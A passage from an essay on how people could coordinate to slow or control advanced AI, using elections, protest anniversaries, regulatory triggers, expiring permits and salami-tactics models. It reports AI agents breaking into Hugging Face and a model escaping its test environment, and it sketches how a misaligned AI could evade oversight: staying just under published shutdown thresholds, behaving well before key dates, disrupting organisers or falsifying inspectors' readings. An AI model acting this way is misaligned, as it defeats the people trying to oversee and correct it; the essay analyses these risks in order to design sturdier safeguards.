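A poll taken only after the incident can't show that the incident changed anyone's mind. The evidence on timing is about data centres, and it suggests an earlier cause. Lichtenberg cites three polling and research groups that found opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026, months before the agents broke into Hugging Face. By September, at least 71% of people opposed having one built near them. In a separate survey, 77% worried about higher electricity prices.

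People had also acted on that opinion before July. In the first three months of the year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects worth about $130 billion. During the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, moved to pause or restrict construction, although both had earlier welcomed the industry.

Data centres have some of the features that make elections useful for coordination. A proposed building has an address, and local officials usually have to approve it by some date, so neighbours know where to go and what to ask for. They can oppose it together even if one fears for the water supply and another fears superintelligence. A general complaint that "AI is moving too fast" doesn't give people a place, a deadline or a specific demand. The campaign against data centres suggests that people will act together over AI when they have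 a specific thing to stop, but most of those who took part were probably not thinking about misaligned AI.

### Did the companies slow down?

Besides pausing training, OpenAI moved staff to security and safety. In September, Altman said the company would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI described the setback to its research as significant. These were one company's decisions about its own business, and the damage the incident had done to its reputation was reason enough to make them.

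Companies kept releasing new models. On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented a range of new products, including a personal assistant designed to work more independently. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). On 18 November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, roughly the time since the accord. Artificial Analysis reported on the release in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

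Some companies may have slowed down despite these releases. They may have trained the models before September, and outsiders don't know how many more they would otherwise have released. Amodei had also warned that progress would "still seem fast" under his plan. But a slowdown that outsiders cannot detect does little to reassure a rival deciding whether to slow down too.

Counting releases may also miss development that continues inside companies. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported on 24 November that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought training should stop, while others thought the problem could be fixed. Staff were also debating whether to keep future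 models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. A company could therefore stop releasing models, which the public would notice, and carry on with the development that worries its employees most.

### Beliefs, numbers and a plan

The responses differ a good deal in what they committed people to:

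| Date | Who acted | What they did | What it committed them to |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Paused some training | A delay that it could end when it chose |
| 28 July | 1,134 employees of rival companies | Asked for tools to control the pace of AI | Nothing further |
| 8 September | Coxon | Resigned and issued a warning | The loss of his job |
| 12 September | Leaders of four rival developers | Endorsed a slower pace | Outside evaluators, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
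| 29 September | Six companies and the president | Signed the accord | Controls and audits that no court can enforce |

There is good evidence that the incident changed what people inside the industry believed about AI, which is the first of a focal event's three functions. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and Amodei named it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Both men had commercial and political reasons to care how people saw them, but both also accepted some restrictions on their own companies.

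The incident did more to show people what others believed. Within eight weeks, people at rival companies had learned that more than a thousand of their counterparts wanted some way to slow down, and then that their counterparts' bosses did too. Musk's reply was especially informative because few people expected it.

Almost nobody settled how to act, and the wording that won agreement made this harder. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi praised "Pacing the Frontier" for preferring "pacing" to "pause" or "shutdown", and for asking only to prepare for a future intervention, which let more people sign. But a person who wanted to stop all training and one who wanted only better audits could both support "pacing", so each learned little about what the other would do. Nobody had defined the speed at which a company would be breaking its word, so people had no shared test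 like the one in Belgrade, where everyone could see whether Milošević had left office.

In a letter of 4 September (New York State Assembly, 2026), the legislators who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing. The replies of 12 September contained no such framework.

### What can't one case show?

Events in the autumn of 2026 might have been similar without the Hugging Face incident. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades, and the government began restricting the most advanced models soon afterwards. In June, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. On 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed the incident, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google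 DeepMind broadly agreed on regulation. The day before the disclosure, OpenAI described another incident, in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. More incidents became public in October, from a British government test and from Anthropic's work.

The companies may also have feared legislators more than they feared their own models. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal, and members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI before the election. If this pressure explains the statements of 12 September, the incident mattered mainly because it alarmed politicians, and the companies' agreement could fade once politicians lose interest.

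Thompson and Kuntz could make a stronger argument about stolen elections because they compared them with earlier provocations that had failed to unite people in the same countries. The nearest equivalent here is to compare Coxon and Sharma, who resigned from the same company seven months apart and gave similar warnings. About a hundred times as many people saw Coxon's warning as saw Sharma's. But several other things happened between the two resignations: the turn against data centres, the discovery of the security flaws, the break-in, the employees' statement and the approach of an election. Any one of these could have created the larger audience, or it may have taken several together.

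The case also does not show how people would respond to an AI that resisted their attempts to stop it. OpenAI could still switch its model off, and did. The agents left written records that investigators could read, and no AI told the public that the incident was unimportant or offered one company a reward for refusing to cooperate with the others. The companies failed to agree on a slower pace even though only their own competition divided them.

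## Could a date or a trigger be fixed in advance?

The industry leaders who endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 did not set a start date or a condition that would trigger it. They could have set either, much as electoral law sets a polling day and a winning share of the vote. But an opponent can prepare for a date that everyone knows. Researchers have measured this in China, where dissidents and police watch for the same anniversaries.

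### Anniversaries in China

Carter and Carter (2020), in *Focal Moments and Protests in Autocracies*, compared protests on the anniversaries of failed pro-democracy movements with protests on other days. These anniversaries had nearly 30% more protests than a typical day, and a spike in protests was nearly 50% more likely. Other political, cultural, ethnic and religious anniversaries had no such effect, so holidays and free time do not explain the increase.

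Almendron's *Tiananmen's Other Children*, a reprint of the same researchers' article for general readers, describes the movements behind these dates, including a march from Beijing's Democracy Wall in November 1978, student protests in December 1986 and the Tiananmen Square movement, which the army crushed on 4 June 1989. Few people now demand democracy openly. On 4 June 2017 hundreds of people marched in Hanzhong, ostensibly to collect unpaid benefits from a steel plant, but their banner read "The Government Works for Me!" The workers may only have wanted their money, and any single protest can fall on an anniversary by chance, so the difference in the number of protests is stronger evidence than one banner.

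A public date helps protesters to coordinate, but it also tells the government when to expect them. Carter and Carter argue that the benefit outweighs the danger where repression is harshest, because people there cannot safely organise in any other way. But the government was nearly twice as likely to repress a protest on one of these anniversaries as on an ordinary day. If an ordinary day had 100 protests and the police broke up 20 of them, an anniversary would have about 130 and the police would break up about 52. That would leave 78 undisturbed, compared with 80 on the ordinary day.

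Police also act before anyone has protested. Truex (2019), in *Focal Points, Dissident Calendars, and Preemptive Repression*, examined detentions of Chinese dissidents from 1998 to 2014 and attributed more than 20% of them to the approach of such dates alone. These detentions tended to be shorter than others and to involve fewer formal criminal procedures, apparently because the state wanted to hold many of these people only until the date had passed. Dissidents in RFA's *China's stability maintenance system kicks into high gear on ‘sensitive dates’* also describe being guarded or put under house arrest up to two weeks before National Day. The authorities were still silencing commemorations of Tiananmen in 2026, according to CIVICUS Monitor's *China* (2026).

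Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2024), in *Surveillance of Repression*, show in a model that prevention makes protest less predictable, perhaps because a regime stops the protests it can foresee. But a regime cannot always control what a date means. Pfaff and Yang, in *Double-edged rituals and the symbolic resources of collective action*, recount that communist leaders hoped to use the many anniversaries that fell in 1989 to celebrate their achievements, while dissidents used them to condemn the system.

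A misaligned AI could prepare for a date more easily than a police force can. It could behave impeccably for the month before, offer something popular that week, or disrupt the accounts people were using to organise. It could also finish what it was doing before the date. People planning action against an AI would therefore do better to pick a date on which somebody must make a decision, such as an election, than an anniversary, which the AI could easily wait out because nothing has to happen on it.

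### The American midterms of November 2026

The United States had such a date on 3 November 2026, when voters elected a new Congress and many state governors. AI was a prominent subject of the campaign. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on general-election advertisements about data centres, according to *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026). Democrats paid for $140 million and Republicans for $28 million. The firm that tracked the advertisements could not identify any that openly argued for data centres.

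Pew Research Center's *On Facebook and Instagram, Political Ads Are Increasingly Critical of Data Centers* (2026) shows how quickly this happened. Pew used an AI model to classify 20,751 advertisements and checked 300 of the classifications against those of human coders. From January to October, the share of advertisements supporting data centres fell from 42% to 3%, while the share criticising them rose from 31% to 57%. The most common topics were large corporations, energy, the environment and water.

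Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements about holding technology companies accountable. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to keep using this message, so it had a reason to count generously. Even so, the most common themes it found were the cost of living and corruption, while warnings about the dangers of AI itself were among the newer ones.

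Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that voters also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. A measure usually reaches the ballot where people are already arguing about a project, so these places were not a representative sample of the country. But according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), big majorities of voters across the country also opposed having a data centre built in their community.

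Estimates of how much AI influenced people's votes vary widely, largely because pollsters asked different questions. Mills quotes a Republican pollster who found that 1% of voters named AI as the reason for their vote, the lowest of all the options. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that when voters could rate several issues separately, more than half called data centres a crucial or major factor. The Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows* (2026) describes a survey of about 100,000 voters in which about a quarter called AI "crucial", but about nine in ten called the cost of living a crucial or major factor. Reason points out that voters' main worry about data centres is the price of electricity, so someone who voted against high bills may also have been voting against data centres.

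Many of the same people fear losing control of AI. A survey of 1,000 registered voters in late September found that 58% opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over such a system. But "control" meant something broader to the voters whom one Democratic adviser met. At the event that Mills covered, he said they felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control" and were not angry about any one thing that AI had done.

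The parties are also further apart on AI risk than on data centres. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. A Stanford law professor quoted by Mills saw little difference between the parties in places that voted to restrict data centres. Americans with different worries united over data centres but not over loss of control. The election gave them no way to unite over loss of control directly, because the country has no national referendum and a vote for a senator covers every issue at once.

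Politicians could still learn something about public opinion from the results. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI funding groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. The overall record looks better because so many of the supported candidates were in safe seats. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports wins for 41 of the 48 candidates supported by Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, and ten of the 17 supported by Public First, which wants stricter rules. Some winners quickly promised action. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes one senator who looked forward to issuing a great many subpoenas. But a bill to regulate AI will usually need 60 of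 the 100 votes in the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future noted after the election.

### Why a forecast makes a poor deadline

People who worry about advanced AI often plan around the year they expect it to arrive. The best-known such forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The forecasters have since revised their expectations several times.

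In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put the decisive period between late 2027 and mid-2029. By April, Kokotajlo's middle estimate for an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The group's forecasts became slightly shorter again in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all expected AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers at some point in 2027. Until then, even the most bullish had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

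A good forecaster should make these revisions when the evidence changes, but they are a problem for anyone who wants to use the forecast to set a date for coordinated action. A person who expects the year to move again has a reason to wait for the next update, and so does everyone who expects that person to wait. Forecasters also disagree about the year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees that the November revision was in the right direction but puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at a little under 50%. He warns against plans that need more time than that and plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

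Even if the forecasters agree, outsiders might not know that the milestone had arrived, since a company could conceal that it no longer needed its researchers. The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so, unlike an election date, it could become wrong because people acted on it. If they used the date to organise a successful slowdown, the predicted AI would not appear on time, and critics could say that the alarm had been false.

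### Summits and legal deadlines

International AI summits have fixed dates, and the Paris summit in February 2025 worked as a deadline. At the previous summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris one. Several, including Meta and Google, published or updated theirs in the two weeks before it opened. Each company had to produce a specific document, and anyone could check whether it existed. At the Paris summit, the United States and Britain declined to sign the main declaration, and governments usually face few consequences for missing a summit's goals. Summits also don't give the public anything specific to do.

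The dates when laws take effect are more binding. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, including through fines. Such a date can coordinate the lawyers of companies that must meet the same requirements, but most citizens never hear of it. Legislators can also move it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing high-risk AI rules that were due to take effect in August 2026.

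### Three kinds of trigger

An agreed trigger is an observable condition and a planned response to it, both chosen in advance. With a trigger, people could act whenever a response was needed, without having to guess the right year.

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, and to enforce the agreement. It included examples, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons or letting it copy itself without authorisation, but left the final choice to negotiators. By early December 2026 governments had a proposed deadline but had not yet agreed which acts to prohibit, who would check compliance or what the penalty would be.

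Even a more exact line could cause disputes. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 proposed that no AI should be able to carry out a cyberattack on its own that causes serious financial loss or equivalent harm. Some people would say the agents that broke into Hugging Face crossed this line because they had shown the ability, while others would say they did not because the harm was minor.

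Companies' safety frameworks contain capability thresholds, which commit a developer to extra precautions once its models can do certain dangerous things. Developers have acted on these thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards for a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two thresholds for AI that improves AI. A model reaches "High" if it helps researchers as much as a skilled engineer would, and OpenAI must then protect it better against theft. One way a model can reach "Critical" is by letting the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time needed in 2024. OpenAI should then stop development until it has defined adequate safeguards.

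The blogger therandomarchivist writes in *2027* that OpenAI has classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement. If so, the model reached a threshold in November for the ability that most worried the employees behind "Pacing the Frontier", and it went on sale anyway. The sale did not in itself break OpenAI's promise, because a High classification requires more security but not a halt. But the public could not have treated the classification as a signal to act, because few knew about the threshold and nobody had asked people to do anything when a model reached it.

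A company that promises to obey a threshold can also change it. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped an earlier promise to hold back training whenever its safeguards were inadequate, arguing that stopping alone would not help while competitors continued. That is a reasonable response to a prisoner's dilemma, but it means a rival cannot rely on a company's threshold when deciding whether to wait.

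Laws that require developers to report serious incidents are harder for a company to rewrite. Under a California law in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must tell the state's emergency office about a critical incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. In Europe, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay.

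These duties inform officials rather than the public. California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. California also counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, so the Hugging Face break-in would not have qualified on that ground, although a separate category covers some models that deceive their developers. A report does not trigger any particular restriction. The European Commission can then demand changes to a model or its withdrawal, but it decides case by case.

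### Permissions that lapse unless renewed

A law could also combine a trigger with a date by making permission to develop advanced AI expire on a set day unless the legislature votes to renew it. The condition would be easy to see, because everyone would know the date and whether the legislature had voted to renew.

American surveillance law offers an example. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The legal provision behind the programme expired on 1 June 2015 because Congress could not agree on how to renew it. Within two days Congress passed a law that ended bulk collection. The revelations had made people angry two years earlier, but the expiry date forced legislators to decide.

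Expiry also changes who has to assemble a majority. A bill to restrict AI usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop it. If permission expired, its supporters would need the 60 votes to renew it, and 41 senators who wanted stronger safeguards could block renewal until they got them. Opponents of an AI could do this without agreeing on a plan, as long as they agreed that they were not yet satisfied.

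But renewal can become a formality. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. If hospitals and banks depended on an AI by the time its permission ran out, few legislators would be willing to let the permission lapse, and the AI could time its most helpful behavior to a renewal date set years earlier. A permission covering only new training runs would be easier to refuse, because existing services could continue.

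Parts of this idea already exist for AI. Under the EU AI Act, certificates issued by outside bodies for some high-risk systems last four or five years at most, and the provider must then have the system reassessed. Each certificate has its own expiry date, so the certificates don't create a shared occasion for the public. Altman proposed in 2023 that a government agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw the licence. But none of the prominent licensing proposals seems to rely on a single day when every frontier developer's permission would end.

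### What would make a trigger usable?

The table compares these arrangements with the electoral rule that a losing leader must go.

| Trigger | Who can see that it is met | Who can change it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader loses an election | Anyone who trusts the count | Usually the legislature | The leader leaves office |
| Global red lines | Nobody, until there is an agreed list | Governments | Nothing yet |
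| A company's capability threshold | The company and any evaluators it admits | The company | More safeguards, or in extreme cases a halt |
| A reportable incident | The developer, then officials | The legislature | A report, and perhaps an investigation |
| An expired permission | Everyone | The legislature | The permitted activity must stop |

A trigger for AI would need the qualities that make the electoral rule work. It would have to describe something observable, such as a published measurement, because people cannot respond together to a vague sense that AI has become too powerful. Someone other than the developer would have to check it, as volunteers did with parallel vote counts. The developer should not be able to redefine it once it becomes inconvenient. It would also have to specify the action, who takes it and how soon.

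The first two requirements are hard to meet, as attempts to measure the speed of AI research show. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, as Lifland and colleagues reported in November. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. If companies had agreed to pause when their speed doubled, they could now dispute whether it had. They could avoid this by tying the pause to the evaluator's published estimate instead of the true speed. Elections work in a similar way, since the candidate with more counted votes wins even if a perfect count might have come out differently.

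An AI can learn from a published trigger how far it can safely go. Suppose an AI gains from the harm it does, people can repair any harm below 50 units, and they have agreed to shut it down at 30. It will presumably stop at 29. This is bad, but it may be better than having no trigger, because people who have never agreed when to act may not act together even at 60. The trigger makes things worse if people would otherwise have resisted at 20 and now wait for 30. Whoever sets the trigger should therefore put it well below the point where harm becomes irreversible, and state that harm below it is still not permitted. The trigger should also be based on total harm over time, or the AI could do 29 units of harm every month.

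Keeping the trigger secret would not solve the problem, because people who do not know what it is cannot expect one another to respond to it. A vague trigger has a similar disadvantage. In laboratory experiments, groups trying to avoid a shared disaster have cooperated less when they did not know the exact threshold for it.

Inspectors can make the trigger public and keep their methods secret. Anti-doping agencies publish the list of banned substances but do not tell athletes when they will be tested. If the trigger were a reading of 30 and measurements could be wrong by 10 units in either direction, an AI that did not know when or how it would be tested would have to stay below 20 to be sure of not setting it off. If the error were much larger, people would start to distrust the readings, as citizens distrust an unreliable vote count. The inspectors would also need instruments and records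 that the AI could not alter, or it could falsify the readings as a ruler who controls the official figures can.

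## Why do people who would resist an open attack let small steps pass?

If people have agreed to shut down an AI at 30 units of harm, and it therefore does 29 every month, it is using salami tactics. The name goes back at least to the late 1940s. According to *Salami Tactics* (2021), the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed he had beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon larger and larger parts of their party, "cutting them off like slices of salami".

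In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling illustrates the use of small steps with a child whose parents forbid him to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Then he wades and goes a little deeper, arguing that it all averages out. Soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight, although no step was very different from what they had just allowed.

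Schelling thought that governments face the same difficulty because nobody can define a commitment in every detail. No country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border, so every country will ignore some trespassing, and usually nobody knows exactly how much. An intruder can find out by stopping a convoy or flying over the border. If the other side objects, the intruder calls it an accident. If nobody objects, the intruder does it again, and the earlier trespass becomes a precedent.

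Slow pressure is also less likely to meet resistance. A landlord who drags a family out of its home will probably provoke a fight. Schelling observed that landlords do better to turn off the water and electricity, because the first day without them is bearable and the second is not much worse.

### Twelve small steps

Suppose an opponent wants to take 60 units of resources from a group, and the group can stop any attempt by using 10 units. If the opponent tries to take everything at once, the group resists, because it uses 10 units to save 60. If the opponent instead takes 5 units at a time, resisting any one step uses 10 units to save 5, so a group that judges each step by itself lets it pass. After twelve steps, the group has lost all 60 units.

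A group that looks ahead should resist the first step if doing so would end the whole sequence, because resistance would then cost 10 and save 60, just as it would against the open seizure. Each step the group lets pass loses another 5, but resistance is still worthwhile at the tenth step, when 15 remains to be saved. The small size of the steps therefore does not explain why people put up with them.

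People may let a small step pass because they doubt that more are coming. Suppose a group thinks there is a 30% chance that its opponent plans twelve steps and a 70% chance that it will stop after one. Resisting now would do the group 10 units of harm. Waiting would do 5 units of harm from the first step, plus a 30% chance of 10 more from resisting the second, for an average of 8. With these numbers, the group should wait whenever it thinks further steps are less than 50% likely. But a second step would show that the opponent had not stopped, and the group would then resist. Doubt can justify letting all twelve steps pass only if each new step again seems likely to be the last, and a group that still believed this at the twelfth step would already have been wrong eleven times.

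Short-sightedness also has to be fairly severe to explain passivity. A group that considers only the current step and the next one sees a loss of 10, which is no more than it would lose by resisting. If it looked one step further, it would see a loss of 15 and resist.

Neither explanation accounts for the fact that a group consists of separate people. Suppose the opponent advances in twelve similar steps, and stopping it requires 60 out of 100 people to resist at the same step. Ninety-six are willing to resist once, but each chooses the step independently and at random. About eight people then resist at each step, so all twelve steps succeed, although almost everybody has resisted at some point. An open seizure would have given the 96 a single moment to respond to, but none of the twelve steps stands out from the others.

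Failure to coordinate can explain why people resist the open seizure but accept the small steps, because it makes resistance less likely to succeed against a small step than against a large one. A poor chance of success that was the same in both cases would not explain this, because if that chance were below one in six, the group would do better to submit to the open seizure too.

### When each step makes the next harder to resist

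The example has assumed so far that resistance always costs 10. But an opponent that has taken control of the police or the newspapers is harder to resist than one that hasn't. Suppose each successful step raises the cost of resisting by 5:

| Step | Cost of resisting at this step | Loss that resistance would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 |
| 3 | 20 | 50 |
| 6 | 35 | 35 |
| 9 | 50 | 20 |

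From the seventh step onwards, resisting would do the group more harm than it would prevent. If the group spends the first six steps deciding whether the opponent is dangerous, it may reach the right answer only after it no longer has reason to resist.

People may let small steps pass even with perfect foresight. In Fearon's model of two states dividing territory, one state repeatedly takes what it wants, and the other can accept the loss or go to war to reverse it. War is destructive and eliminates one of the two, and each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it holds. Both states look ahead, yet one can still lose territory to the other through a series of small concessions. Resistance reliably ends the sequence in the twelve-step example, but in this model it risks elimination, so people who foresee every step can still prefer a small loss today to a fight in which they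 might lose everything.

Salami tactics can also fail. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had kept adding to its presence in Cuba without realising that the United States would tolerate only so much. He suggested that a country that cannot respond to every small trespass should get a reputation for sometimes overreacting. With a one-in-five chance of resistance at each of the twelve steps, and one act of resistance enough to end the sequence, the opponent has only about a 7% chance of completing it. A government can follow this strategy because it can decide to respond and then order its forces to act. If the members of a crowd each respond at random, they end up acting separately, like the 96 people who chose different steps.

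### Do people notice that the steps are adding up?

Elected leaders who want to escape voters' control now tend to weaken democracy gradually instead of cancelling elections. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard, 2021) draws on sixteen cases and gives three reasons why these abuses succeed: polarisation, the leader's control of the legislature, and the gradual pace of the abuses, which divides and disorients the opposition.

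*Dynamic Democratic Backsliding* (Yeung, 2025) tested whether starting small protects a leader. In January 2024, 4,234 American adults read about an imaginary governor who belonged to their own party and shared their policy views. The governor took six actions, three months apart. After each one, participants said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election, which some states allow before a governor's term ends.

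Yeung randomly assigned participants to four versions. In one, the governor committed six breaches of democratic principles, in order from the mildest (barring election officials from accepting money from non-profit organisations) to the most serious (proposing to abolish the bipartisan election commission). Another version presented the same breaches in the opposite order, and a third presented them in a mixed order. In the last, the governor took controversial but democratic actions, such as vetoing a bill.

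| Version | Would remove the governor after one action | After two actions | Never, in all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest breach first | 30% | 46% | 18–19% |
| Most serious breach first | 52% | 68% | 18–19% |
| No breaches | Fewer than with breaches | Fewer than with breaches | 40% |

Participants were somewhat slower to vote for the governor's removal when the sequence started mildly, but by the end about four in five had done so at least once, whichever order they saw. This is what we would expect from the example of the 30% chance. People gave the governor the benefit of the doubt after one small breach, and fewer did so after each further one. They also reacted more strongly to breaches of democratic principles than to ordinary controversies, even though the governor was on their side.

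Yeung's participants had an easier task than real voters. The survey asked for a decision after every action, so they could not overlook one. Voting for removal took no effort and exposed them to no danger, and nothing the governor did made removal harder later, whereas in the table of rising costs a delay of a few steps could have been decisive. The participants also decided alone. The experiment is good evidence that many people recognise a series of small abuses, but people who recognise one could still wait for each other to act.

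The order of the steps may matter less than the theory of salami tactics suggests. A mixed sequence protected the governor about as well as a steadily worsening one. But people in an earlier test had rated all six actions as fairly similar in harmfulness, from 50 to 68 on a scale that ran to about 100, so a sequence that ended in a coup might produce a different result.

### Why voters might accept the loss knowingly

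Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, built a model in which every step does make the leader harder to remove. They wanted to explain how a catastrophe can come about through steps that its victims do not resist in time. Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, describe its main assumptions:

- Citizens do not value democracy for its own sake. They value it because it lets them replace a leader with a better one.
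- The leader's policies differ somewhat from what citizens want. At each election a challenger appears, who either wants exactly what they want or is an extremist whose policies are worse than the leader's.
- In each period the leader can tilt elections a little further, which raises the chance of staying in office after losing the voters' support. These advantages accumulate.
- Citizens then decide whether to keep supporting the leader.

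In the model, a citizen's loss is the square of the distance between the policy they want and the policy they get. Suppose the extremist is at a distance of 1 and the leader at 0.3, so citizens lose 1 under the extremist and 0.09 under the leader. When the challenger is an extremist, keeping the leader reduces citizens' loss by 0.91 in that term. If only one challenger in ten is good, being able to switch to a good one reduces their loss by an average of about 0.009 per term. Citizens will keep this leader even though they can see him tilting the elections.

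If the leader is at 0.9 and half of all challengers are good, keeping him instead of an extremist makes these citizens better off by only 0.19 now, but losing the ability to replace him makes them worse off by about 0.4 in every later term. They therefore have good reason to remove a leader who tilts elections, even if an extremist takes over for a while.

Citizens' willingness to remove a leader does not always protect democracy. If they dislike him so much that they will vote against him whatever he does, his only hope of staying in office is to tilt elections. Luo and Przeworski therefore conclude that democracy is safest when citizens find the rival politicians neither very attractive nor very unattractive. Citizens must be willing to punish a leader who tilts elections and also to give one who doesn't some chance of staying in office.

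The model treats the electorate as a single person who understands what is happening, and democracy can still erode, so erosion requires neither ignorance nor a failure to coordinate. People may accept each step because they want what they get in return. In the twelve-step example, if the opponent gave back 6 every time it took 5, a group that valued both equally would have no reason to object. Accepting could still be a mistake if the steps also took away the group's ability to object later, when the opponent stopped giving anything back.

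In a model by Chiopris and colleagues, which Grillo and colleagues also review, voters cannot tell whether a leader who proposes to change the institutions only wants to carry out a policy or secretly wants to become an autocrat. They accept changes up to a limit, which is lower the more they suspect the leader. In one outcome of the model, both kinds of leader propose a change right at that limit, so voters cannot tell from its size which kind they have.

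### When do legal limits stop small steps?

A constitution that draws a line in advance doesn't fully solve this problem, because no constitution covers every possible manoeuvre and leaders can do a lot of damage without breaking the law. *Democracy by Deterrence* (Helmke, Kroeger and Paine, 2021) asks why parties sometimes refrain from using legal opportunities to tilt elections.

In one model, each of two parties has an equal chance of winning a fair election. The party in office can tilt the next election in its favour, up to a limit set by law. Each party refrains as long as the other does, but once either tilts an election, both do so at every opportunity.

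Suppose the law lets either party raise its chance of staying in office from 50% to 70%. If both do so, each still governs half the time in the long run. Now suppose party A can raise its chance to 80%, but party B only to 55%. If both keep doing so, A governs about 69% of the time. B's threat to retaliate no longer deters A, because A would still do better than under fair elections.

Mutual restraint can last only if the limits give both parties similar opportunities to tilt elections. Even a clear limit can still fail if it leaves one party much freer than the other. The limits must also be fairly tight, because the first party to tilt an election gains a temporary lead even when both can do it equally well.

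Helmke and colleagues applied this argument to the United States. American law forbids statutes that target people for their party membership, but it allows electoral maps that weaken the influence of urban voters and identification rules that make voting harder for poorer people and minorities. As these groups came to vote mainly for the Democrats, Republicans gained more opportunities to tilt elections through rules that looked neutral. Helmke and colleagues documented this difference between the parties with state data, but did not claim to have ruled out other explanations for the parties' behaviour.

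In this model, the most important steps are those that weaken the other side's ability to retaliate, even if they take little else. In the twelve-step example, a group that could resist only once would do better to defend its means of resistance than the largest slice. People who want to keep control of an AI would therefore have to protect their ability to switch it off while a shutdown would still do them little harm.

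### What if nobody knows where the disaster begins?

People might resist in time if they knew which step would be one too many. Economists have studied a version of this problem in climate change experiments where each player can pay to help prevent a disaster that would hurt everyone.

Suppose ten people each have 20 to spend, and a disaster will cost each of them 30 unless the group pays at least 100 in total. If they each pay 10, they are safe. Anyone who pays 9 instead saves 1 but causes the disaster and loses 30, so nobody wants to pay less. The group can also get stuck with nobody paying, because one person cannot reach 100 alone. The ten are in the same position as the hundred people who wanted to stop an AI, and they can succeed if they expect one another to pay.

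Now suppose the amount required could be anything from 50 to 150, with every value equally likely. A person who pays one unit less saves 1 but raises the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, which costs them 0.3 on average. The uncertainty therefore turns a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma, in which everybody has a reason to pay less even though all ten would be better off if they each paid 15 and removed the danger.

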